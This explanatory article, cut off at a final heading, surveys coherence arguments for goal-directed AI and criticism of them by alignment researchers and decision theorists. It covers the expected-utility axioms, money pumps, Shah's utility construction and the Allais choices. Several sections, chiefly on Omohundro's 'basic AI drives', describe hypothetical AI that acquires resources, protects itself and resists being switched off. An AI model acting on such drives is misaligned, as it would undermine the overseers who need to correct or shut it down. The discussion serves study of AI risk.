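# Coherence arguments for goal-directed AI, as criticized by alignment researchers and by decision theorists

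## What coherence arguments claim about advanced AI

Coherence arguments claim that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as though they maximize expected utility, which means scoring every possible outcome with a number and always taking the option with the highest average score. The arguments draw on a 1940s result in decision theory, the study of rational choice, that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions behaves this way. They add that an agent that behaves otherwise is liable to lose things it values and get nothing back, and that a sufficiently capable AI would avoid such losses. Many writers on AI risk have inferred that such an AI will also pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

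Alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue intended aims, have objected that we learn little about whether a system has goals by knowing that it fits the description. Decision theorists, the philosophers and economists who study rational choice, have questioned whether an agent has to fit the description to avoid losses. Some people belong to both groups.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

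The theory concerns an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, and the options it chooses between. Since the results of a choice are usually uncertain, the theory treats each option as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A holiday with a 70% chance of sun and a 30% chance of rain is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which has a single outcome with probability 1.

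X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. It is indifferent between them when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The expression pX + (1−p)Z is a lottery over lotteries that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what has to be true of such preferences for a utility function to fit them. Their theorem has four axioms, given here as they stand in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay critical of coherence arguments:

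- Completeness. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two options, if only as a tie.
- Transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Nothing is so good, or so bad, that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

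An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The numbers in a utility function come from an agent's choices between lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to a week at home. Set u(Rome) = 1 and u(home) = 0 as arbitrary endpoints. The agent then chooses between Leeds for certain and a lottery that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. It takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and Leeds if p is close to 0. If it is indifferent at p = 0.6, then u(Leeds) = 0.6. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, gives a function that fits the same choices equally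 well.

Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem because it shows that an agent can be described in a certain way. An agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer if some utility function matches its preferences, whether or not the agent computes or contains one. The "only if" half of the theorem rules out this representation for any agent that violates an axiom, including an agent that neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them.

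### How incoherent preferences cost money

The money pump connects the axioms to loss, which does not appear in the theorem itself. It is a series of trades in which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

The classic case is a violation of transitivity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, illustrates it with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she will pay one cent for each swap to a slice she prefers. (In Yudkowsky's version she pays only for the first.) She starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar. She pays a cent to exchange the mushroom for pineapple, another to exchange the pineapple for onion, and a third to exchange the onion for mushroom. She now has the slice she began with and only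 97 cents, and she would lose another three cents if she repeated the cycle.

No utility function fits these preferences, since it would require u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion). The customer has also followed what decision theorists call a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect she cares about and better in none. She could have kept her slice and her three cents. Any consistent ranking of the three pizzas would have spared her the loss, whichever one she ranked first.

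Yudkowsky gives a second money pump, for the independence axiom, based on choices that many people make. Most experimental subjects choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

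The contradiction can lose the subject money. The second pair of gambles is equivalent to a coin flip followed by the first pair: on heads he gets nothing, and on tails he faces the original choice. Suppose a switch determines which of the two original gambles he plays on tails, and it starts on the certain million. Before the flip, he is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, he is choosing between a certain million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays another cent to move it back. He would have been two cents better off leaving the switch alone, or one cent better off if the coin had landed heads.

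Both stories leave out foresight. Suppose the pizza customer knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing one ends the trading. She can work out that if she accepts the onion slice, she will then swap it for mushroom. Accepting the second trade would therefore take her from pineapple to mushroom at a cost of two cents, so she declines it. She ends up with pineapple and 99 cents, which she prefers to what she started with. The man at the switch can likewise avoid losing money by foreseeing that he would switch back. The money pumps that matter in decision theory are therefore those meant to work on an agent that knows every offer beforehand. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers such a pump for each of the four axioms. Much of the dispute is over whether his pumps succeed.

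### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on software that could improve itself, was an early source for applying coherence arguments to AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes his central claim that an agent can avoid vulnerabilities only if its preferences are "representable by a utility function" and it chooses to maximize expected utility. He used "vulnerability" to mean anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

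Omohundro explained why he preferred this to the usual axioms in a talk that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms that a rational agent had to accept. But an AI that came about in some complicated way might not obey them, and Omohundro thought it "a much stronger argument" that disobeying them would leave the system worse off. His example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving from one city to the next.

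In the talk, Omohundro also described how an AI would come to be free of such loops. He gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had never weeded out this weakness because natural selection only corrects mistakes that come up, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself could search for mistakes that had not come up yet, and would have a reason to remove each one it found.

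Omohundro argued that an expected-utility maximizer will tend to acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, because having more of them makes nearly any goal easier to reach. It will also tend to protect itself, since its goals go unmet in most futures where it no longer runs. These were two of his four "drives"; the others were efficiency and creativity. He thought a system could go without a drive if its goals explicitly ruled it out, though at some disadvantage. *The Basic AI Drives*, which he published in February 2008, brought the argument to a wider audience. The *AGI-08 Talk* he gave on the paper in Memphis that March has perhaps the bluntest version. He said that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some utility function, and that otherwise it is "vulnerable to being exploited". He warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off.

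Omohundro began the Memphis talk by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. On that definition, the system has goals before any theorem is applied, and the theorem adds the requirement that those goals be consistent. He also expected such systems to hold their utility function explicitly and protect it from tampering, which is a much stronger claim than that a utility function could represent them.

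Yudkowsky's essay, written for Arbital, a website of explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, is more careful on this point. It credits Omohundro with the circular journey and generalizes the lesson: if you are not "shooting yourself in the foot" in some particular sense, "we can view you as having coherence property Y". This is a claim about how an observer can describe you. Yudkowsky's main illustration is a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If Robert succeeds, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, such that Robert bought what saved lives for less and turned down what cost more, leaving aside items too large for his budget. If no such price exists, Robert could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't show Robert has a price in mind, and he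 may even find the idea of one repugnant.

The essay claims less about AI than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky calls expected utility the "one obvious candidate" for how a sufficiently advanced machine would look to us, by default and at least approximately, so long as we could not see it running in circles. He grants that perfect coherence takes too much computation, but thinks a powerful machine's remaining lapses would probably be too subtle for people to spot. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the same case at the level of design, arguing that optimization strong enough to remove easily detectable waste should remove any incoherence that a human could predict in advance. In a footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that his demonstrations are not theorems but "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He refers readers to Abraham Wald's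 complete class theorem for the real argument for expected utility, but says he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

### The argument in steps

Put together, and with the joints showing, the argument runs:

1. An agent that is not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
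3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected-utility maximizer.
4. So it will be goal-directed, and will seek resources and resist shutdown as means to its goals.

The first three steps closely follow the version in *There are no coherence theorems*, which says that authors typically go on to suggest the fourth. "Goal-directed" has an intuitive meaning here. Katja Grace (2021) describes it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

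Alignment researchers criticize step 4. The best-known form of their criticism is Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah accepts that powerful agents will look coherent to us, but denies that anything about goals follows from this, because any behaviour fits some utility function. This criticism weakens the later versions of the argument more than Omohundro's, which assumed goals from the start. But his version still needs some other reason to think that advanced AI will have goals at all.

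Decision theorists dispute step 1. They mainly question completeness, and whether lacking some preferences exposes an agent to loss. *There are no coherence theorems* also claims that none of the theorems cited for step 1 establishes it.

Step 2 also has a weak point, because an agent can be vulnerable to a loss without ever suffering one. A customer with circular tastes in pizza loses nothing if nobody offers her the trades. Step 3 therefore requires the AI to be free of the vulnerability, even in situations it will never meet. Omohundro's self-inspecting system was supposed to meet this requirement, but even he added that it would remove its irrationalities only where doing so did not take too many resources.

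### What agents ought to do and what AI will do

Money pumps can support a normative conclusion, that a rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms, and a predictive one, that advanced AI will satisfy them. *There are no coherence theorems* observes that decision theorists usually draw the normative conclusion and writers on AI safety the predictive one, often from the same examples.

Someone can think that people with circular preferences are making a mistake and still expect them to go on making it. Omohundro called the rational agent of economics a poor model of human beings, but expected it to suit machines much better. The prediction that AI systems will become expected-utility maximizers therefore needs a further premise about how they come to be the way they are. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong assessing Omohundro's forecast, objects that the von Neumann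 and Morgenstern theorem he uses does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become one.

The philosopher Adam Bales has most directly examined whether coherence arguments can predict how advanced AI will behave. According to Riley Harris's summary of Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the prediction depends on three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what an expected-utility maximizer will do. Bales rejects all three. A weaker prediction is easier to defend. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI need not satisfy the axioms but will face some pressure to become more coherent. How strong that pressure would be and what might limit it are empirical questions.

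AI systems could also conform to the normative claim because engineers built them to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies a common assumption in the field that engineers should design and analyse AI systems by the standard of expected utility. If engineers did this successfully, the resulting systems would maximize expected utility even if every money-pump argument in the literature failed.

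## Shah's argument that every behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued in a 2018 post that coherence arguments do not let us infer an AI's goals from its intelligence alone. He thinks a separate claim, that people are especially likely to build goal-directed AI, is probably true, and he left it for his next post.

His argument has five steps:

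1. Whatever an agent does, its behaviour maximizes the expectation of some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. So an agent can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed.
4. Coherence arguments show at most that a superintelligent agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer.
5. So they do not show that it will be goal-directed.

Step 2 needs only an example. Most of the work is in step 1, for which Shah gives a short proof.

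### The construction

A history is everything that has happened so far, as a sequence of observations and actions. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action after every possible history, including histories that the agent will never reach if it follows the rule. For any policy at all, Shah defines the utility of taking action a after history h as

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

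The agent collects this amount at each step, and the policy earns the maximum every time.

A robot can twitch or rest at each of three steps. Its policy is to twitch first and then do the opposite of its last action. Each action scores 1 if it follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot always follows the policy, it twitches, rests and twitches, and scores 3. If it rests first instead, it scores 0 for that step, but the policy also covers this history (after a rest, twitch), so the robot can follow it for the remaining two steps and score 2 in total. Of the eight possible sequences of three actions, one scores 3, three score 2, three score 1 and one scores 0.

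The same calculation works for any other policy, even when outcomes depend on chance. No step can yield more than 1, and the policy yields 1 at every step however the world responds, so it also maximizes expected utility.

Shah linked to a paper that contained this construction, thought he had seen it elsewhere too, and did not claim to have invented it. One commenter replied that he had called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function" on LessWrong, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The name fits because nobody can write down U without already knowing the policy, so U is useless for predicting what the agent will do.

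Shah argues that the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem has content even though any behaviour fits some utility function. He notes that most of its axioms concern lotteries, and that an observer of an agent in a deterministic world never sees it choose between lotteries. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking, which the observer can always supply by placing the history the agent chose above those it passed up.

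In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of summarizing choices compactly. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, and without assumptions about the agent's preferences, a full description of its choices has to cover every pair. If the preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the 100 outcomes is enough. If they also satisfy the other axioms, 100 numbers determine the agent's choices between all of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. But the theorem allows any numbers, so it does not determine which outcomes an AI ranks highly, and whether the AI is dangerous depends mainly on that.

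Shah illustrates this with a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should still hold there. But in that universe the theorem implies only that an agent which chooses A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. Shah argues that it would be very odd if we could derive a catastrophe from that.

### When following the policy ends the episode

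The construction works only if the agent cannot prolong its life by breaking the policy. A co-author of the paper Shah linked, apparently the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, pointed out this gap in the comments.

Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off immediately or, if it is still running after the first step, to wait one step and then switch off. Switching off immediately follows the policy, so it scores 1 and ends the episode. If the robot stays on instead, it scores 0 for that step, but it can then follow the policy twice, by waiting and then switching off, for a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A robot that maximized U would therefore stay on at the first step, which violates the policy U was based on.

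Krueger repairs this by giving the agent 0 at every later step once it has deviated from the policy. Staying on now scores 0 in total, while switching off scores 1. The repair works in general because an agent that has followed the policy so far always gets at least 1 more by following it again, and gets nothing from then on if it deviates. A minor drawback is that every action scores 0 after a deviation, so the repaired function no longer specifies what the policy would do in histories the agent would never reach.

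Shah accepted the correction. He had been assuming that the agent runs forever, he said, in which case either version works.

### Agents that maximize utility without having goals

For step 2, Shah gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent whose policy lists a randomly chosen action for each history. The construction provides a utility function for each, yet none seems goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense. It is also hard to see how anyone could exploit them, since they don't appear to want anything they could lose.

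One commenter worried that if the twitching robot wants to go on twitching, it has a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to gain control of resources so that it can repair itself. Shah replied that this describes a different robot, one trying to maximize how much it twitches. He agreed that a superintelligent robot of that kind would be a threat. His own robot is just a random number generator connected to motor controls. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to its breaking down at that exact moment.

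Another commenter gave a utility function for which constant twitching is the best plan even for an agent that thinks ahead. A twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, so all the later twitches together are worth 1/3ᵗ⁺¹ + 1/3ᵗ⁺² + …, which is half of 1/3ᵗ. The agent will therefore never skip a twitch now to protect its future twitching. An observer who sees the robot twitch undisturbed for a year can't tell whether this function fits it better than a plain count of twitches does, because both lead to the same behaviour until something threatens the robot. Only a robot maximizing the plain count would then stop twitching to defend itself.

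Shah thinks a twitching robot could be intelligent in principle, even though it doesn't look like the superintelligence the argument was supposed to be about. It might know how the world will develop and how to steer it towards different outcomes, but not act on that knowledge. For example, it might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on its actions. He "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would ever build such a robot, but that reasoning relies on facts about the people who build AI, not on intelligence alone.

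This is enough for a counterexample, though it relies on a minimal notion of intelligence. Many people wouldn't count knowledge as intelligence if it never affects what an agent does. Shah answers that if intelligence includes having goals by definition, we should ask whether we need to build superintelligent AI in that sense, since something else might be as useful without the same risks.

Shah also makes the argument in terms of preferences. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem assumes an agent that already has preferences, and does not show that an AI must have any. We could say that an AI prefers whichever of two histories it would choose if it had plenty of time to think, but Shah objects that we could say the same of a thermostat or a rock. Anyone who replies that rocks don't choose needs an account of choosing that includes the AI and excludes the rock.

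The argument also affects the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and its designer accidentally gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This function is slightly wrong but would do hardly any harm. Small errors become catastrophic when they concern a high-level concept in a goal, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah would therefore restate the worry as one about slightly wrong goals.

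Shah makes an exception for an agent that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. He expects such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and simple utility functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. Omohundro expected self-improving AI to be built this way, so if he was right about the design, his version of the argument could survive Shah's objection.

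### World states and histories

The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem assumes the agent has preferences over a set of outcomes, but it works for any set. The outcomes could be world states, meaning snapshots of the world at one time, or complete histories.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) shows how much depends on the choice. An agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose its utility depends only on which city it is in and how much money it has, and each dollar is always worth the same to it. Then each destination must be worth at least $50 more to the agent than the city it left. As with the circular tastes in pizza, no utility function of this kind fits, because San Francisco would have to be worth at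 least $150 more than itself.

The difficulty disappears if outcomes are complete histories. A tour of three cities that costs $150 is then a different outcome from a free day in San Francisco, and the agent prefers the tour, as a tourist might. Since only one complete history happens, the agent never faces the same pair of histories twice, so its actions can't reveal circular preferences.

One commenter objected that Shah's argument was beside the point, because Yudkowsky's examples of circular preferences are all about states, and none of them would be circular if the agent could care about arbitrary features of its history. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky can't have meant to include such preferences. Shah agreed, but his point was that the restriction to states comes from an intuition about what AI will care about "rather than being determined by math". The philosopher James Dreier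 had earlier raised essentially the same problem for decision theory in general.

States also leave out things that people care about. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No one could tell from a snapshot of the world whether she had succeeded, because records from earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Someone who refuses to lie also cares about both the outcome and how it comes about. Ngo thinks that nearly everyone has some preferences of this kind, which makes histories more realistic than states for modelling human beings.

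The choice also affects predictions about whether agents will seek power. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, considered reward functions that assign a random value to each state. He proved that for most of them, the best policy for a far-sighted agent tends to keep many possible final states within reach, which he interprets as seeking power. Twitching or doing nothing is still optimal for a few of these reward functions. Turner notes that the pattern does not hold for arbitrary utility functions over whole histories, because these are so unconstrained that any policy is optimal for some function.

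### Ngo's doubts about both definitions

One possible response is to treat outcomes as states, so that coherence rules something out. Ngo argues that this doesn't guarantee that result either when we judge an agent by its observed behaviour.

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment. They are hypothetical preferences, between lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky's claim is about how an agent's behaviour looks over time, when the agent is uncertain about the world and we can observe only some of its choices. To connect the two, we might call an agent coherent if some reward function over states makes each of its observed actions the best one available. But a function that gives every state the same reward makes every action equally good, so any behaviour at all passes the test. We could exclude functions that are indifferent too often, though someone would then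 have to decide how often is too often. (One commenter thought this less arbitrary than Ngo suggests, since a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost never produce a tie.)

Uncertainty makes the problem worse because a rational agent does what is best given its beliefs, and in general we can't infer an AI's beliefs from its behaviour or internal workings. For any limited number of observed actions, some set of starting beliefs, however bizarre, would make them rational. To rule out bizarre beliefs, we would have to require that beliefs be reasonable, and there is no agreed account of what that means.

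An agent also never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Somebody who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later is, strictly speaking, choosing between a different pair of states each time. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no coherence theorem requires an AI to ignore them.

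Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, tried to rescue the argument by grouping histories. Two histories would belong to the same group if no process that might be optimizing an AI would distinguish between them. Such a process is unlikely to distinguish between one random pattern of a robot's twitches and another, so no utility function over the groups could rank the robot's actual pattern above all the alternatives. That would block Shah's construction, although a utility function that was indifferent between the patterns would still fit the robot's behaviour. Ngo replied that if we are going to rely on facts about which goals to expect, going through coherence arguments doesn't help much.

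Ngo concluded that we should predict what AI will do using Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is explicitly subjective, instead of formal coherence. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but still stood by the post's general argument.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had questioned the same picture of AI a month before. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single rational agent directed by a utility function, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. Grace cites section 6.4 of his report for an argument related to Shah's. Drexler's alternative was a collection of separate AI services. Ngo observes that these would have limits on the time and resources they use, which a utility function over single states can't express.

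### Did Yudkowsky assume goals from the start?

Several alignment researchers accepted Shah's proof but thought he had missed the purpose of coherence arguments. Vanessa Kosoy, for example, read Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximizer, and so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it. On this reading, Yudkowsky never tried to derive goals from coherence.

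This fits much of what Yudkowsky wrote. The hospital administrator in his 2017 essay already wants to save lives before the argument about consistency begins. Wei Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also limited his claim to agents that have been through strong and general optimization. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to matter would have been through such optimization, which suggests that he didn't think the conclusion followed from mathematics alone. Shah replied that it doesn't really matter whether Yudkowsky made the stronger claim, because readers come away believing it. He had wanted to correct that impression, and said he would have found the post extremely useful two years earlier.

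Kosoy thinks Shah misread Yudkowsky, but agrees that the inference from coherence to goals fails. Kosoy adds that knowing that goal-directed agents are expected-utility maximizers "doesn't buy us much" without further constraints.

Kosoy also argues for expecting goal-directed AI on separate grounds: protecting ourselves from dangerous AI would require sophisticated long-term plans for acting in the physical world, and a system that can produce such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offers Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy considers this irrelevant because Google Maps works inside a model of the world that its designers gave it, whereas an agent that could build its own model would discover that resources are useful for almost any plan. Kosoy may well be right, but this argument relies on general intelligence and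 planning and doesn't depend on coherence theorems.

### Resources and counterfactual choices

John Wentworth made a more technical objection. He argued that a coherence theorem takes some notion of resources and outcomes and derives from it a notion of expected-utility maximization. We can fit a utility function to any system only if we choose a trivial notion of resources. He therefore called the slogan that all behaviour maximizes expected utility "wildly misleading".

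His example is a bacterium with a limited supply of energy, swimming in search of food. If we assume the bacterium uses energy only to get other things, then swimming in a circle is a waste, and a coherence theorem can imply something about how the bacterium should swim. That prediction might be false, which suggests it has content. Under Shah's construction, the circle isn't a waste because it is treated as what the bacterium values.

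Shah agreed with nearly all of this. If we specify the resource and assume that the agent doesn't care how it gets used up and wants other things the resource can help it get, then the theorems do constrain what the agent does. These assumptions are often easy and obvious for a particular system such as a bacterium, but the argument Shah was attacking doesn't include them. It assumes only that the AI is intelligent. Wentworth accepted this as a fair answer and said he and Shah basically agreed, though he still thought many readers had come away with too low an opinion of coherence arguments.

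Wentworth also pointed out that the construction is weaker when we know what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, and Shah conceded that expected-utility maximization isn't vacuous in that case. If we could offer an agent every possible pair of lotteries over complete histories, its choices might be cyclic or violate independence, and then no utility function over those histories would fit them. "Any behaviour" in step 1 therefore has to mean what an agent does over its one history, or what its policy would have it do, rather than every hypothetical choice we could offer it. Shah didn't think this helped his opponents much, because someone who knows only that a future AI will be intelligent doesn't know what it would choose in these hypothetical cases.

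### Simplicity and computational limits

Two further replies try to restore the link to goals by asking how complicated the utility function is. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that we can model any system as an expected-utility maximizer and asks when it is a good idea to do so. It usually is for a chess program, because asking what we would play if we wanted to win is a better way to predict its next move than going through its code by hand. Modelling a bottle cap this way has no such benefit.

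Fernandez makes the idea more precise using the length of computer programs. One program predicts the twitching robot's behaviour by printing "twitch" repeatedly. Another contains a model of the world, calculates the consequences of each possible movement, and selects the one that scores best on the utility function from Shah's construction. The second program is far longer and its predictions are no better. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximizer. The answer depends a little on the programming language, but switching languages changes the lengths being compared by no more than a fixed amount.

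Shah replied that this proves too much if we use it as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, and they have no need to fear a takeover. This is a good objection to the looser version of the test, where the answer depends on who is doing the modelling. It is weaker against the version about shortest programs, since a short program that predicted a laptop would presumably not work by giving it goals. But that version only defines goal-directedness. To predict that a highly intelligent AI will be goal-directed, we would also need to know that its shortest description will involve a utility function. Fernandez thinks we should expect something close to this, but leaves the argument for another post.

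Another commenter doubted that the test would help in practice. To apply it to a proposed AI design, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with what various utility maximizers would do. By then we could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive us.

Krueger, who thought Shah's conclusion was correct and "HIGHLY valuable", argued from physical limits. Shah's agent has a randomly chosen action for every history. If it receives one of two possible observations at each step, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations after 300 steps, or about 10⁹⁰. This is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate action for each. Any real AI will have to treat many histories alike, and Krueger suggested that this brings it closer to caring about states.

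Limits on computation rule out most of the policies for which the construction provides a utility function, because they are too complicated to store. But as Shah pointed out, we could still build a robot that twitches at random, since it only has to generate each movement when the time comes. The agent that prefers the letter A is just as easy to build. The limits therefore still allow a lot of very simple behaviour that has no goal. Shah agreed with Krueger's broader point to the extent that it was about economic efficiency, which Shah had discussed in his next post as a reason people might build goal-directed AI.

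Shah's general answer to his critics was that each had added a premise. He thinks the coherence argument "goes through fine" if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but only because this assumes goal-directedness from the start. Yudkowsky replied years later that Shah had missed how the argument works, because training in almost any environment that grades later outcomes would eliminate a preference for histories full of circular trades. This reply also adds a premise, about how people train AI.

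## The same problem in decision theory: how finely outcomes are described

Shah's proof relies on the freedom to choose which differences make two outcomes count as distinct objects of preference. Philosophers were arguing about this choice, called outcome individuation, in the early 1990s. If any difference may count, no behaviour violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

James Dreier, a philosopher at Brown University, applied this to circular preferences in *Rational preference* (1996). He considers someone who chooses X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another, and Z over X on a third. Her preferences need not be circular if she cares about how the options differed between occasions. The Y she took on the second occasion came later than the Y she turned down on the first, and she got it by passing up Z, whereas she would have got the first Y by passing up X.

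This excuse always works. If X/Y means "X, having passed up Y", her three choices were X/Y over Y/X, Y/Z over Z/Y, and Z/X over X/Z. Transitivity links two comparisons only when they share an outcome, and these share none. The same is true with more options. Ten options, for example, give 45 possible pairs and 90 outcomes, each belonging to only one pair.

Dreier hoped decision theory could explain what it is to choose rationally, but he thought "maximize expected utility" was a very misleading way to put its advice. If your preferences satisfy the axioms, you are already maximizing a utility function, and if they don't, there is none for you to maximize. We work out the utilities from the preferences, as with the holiday in Leeds, but the slogan suggests that utility is a quantity we could discover independently of your preferences and that you ought to get more of it. Dreier's replacement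 was "Attend to the Axioms!" That makes individuation a serious problem for him, because the advice is worthless if no choice could go against it.

### The Allais choices

Redescribing outcomes can also make choices that seem to violate independence consistent with it. The best-known example, which the French economist Allais published in 1953, closely resembles the pair of gambles that Yudkowsky used. An agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets and has to choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

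| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because they like the certainty of A. They also choose D over C because, if they will probably get nothing either way, they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million.

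These choices violate independence. On the first eleven tickets, A and C both give $1 million for certain, while B and D both give a gamble, G, with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. On the other 89 tickets, A gives the same prize as B, and C gives the same prize as D. Someone who prefers a certain $1 million to G should therefore choose both A and C, and someone who prefers G should choose both B and D. Someone indifferent between them should be indifferent in both choices.

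The contradiction also appears in the utilities. Choosing A over B requires

u($1m) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m), so 0.11u($1m) > 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5m).

Choosing D over C requires

0.90u($0) + 0.10u($5m) > 0.89u($0) + 0.11u($1m), so 0.01u($0) + 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

No numbers satisfy both.

Now suppose the agent explains that drawing ticket 1 in gamble B would be much worse than simply getting nothing, because he would know that he had turned down a certain million. We can treat "nothing, after passing up a sure million" as a separate outcome. Give it a utility of −100, and give ordinary nothing 0, $1 million 100 and $5 million 115. The expected utilities are then:

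- A: 100
- B: (0.01 × −100) + (0.10 × 115) + (0.89 × 100) = 99.5
- C: 0.11 × 100 = 11
- D: 0.10 × 115 = 11.5

He now maximizes expected utility by choosing A and D. If we had not split the outcome, B would have had an expected utility of 100.5, which is higher than A's.

This redescription is still testable, because it treats every case of passing up a sure million and getting nothing as the same kind of outcome. It implies that he will give up a certain million for a gamble between $5 million and nothing only if his chance of winning is above about 93%. The same four numbers also fit the choices in Yudkowsky's example.

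They even protect the man at the switch from losing his two cents. If he moves the switch to the $5 million gamble before the coin flip, he knows he will be able to move it back on tails, so playing the gamble would then mean passing up a sure million. He therefore prefers to leave the switch alone and pays nothing.

If we instead included the whole set of alternatives in the description of every outcome, each set could have its own utilities and none of these predictions would follow. Redescribing outcomes can therefore improve a theory of what someone wants or leave it without predictions, depending on which differences between outcomes we allow.

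### Broome's limit on what may count

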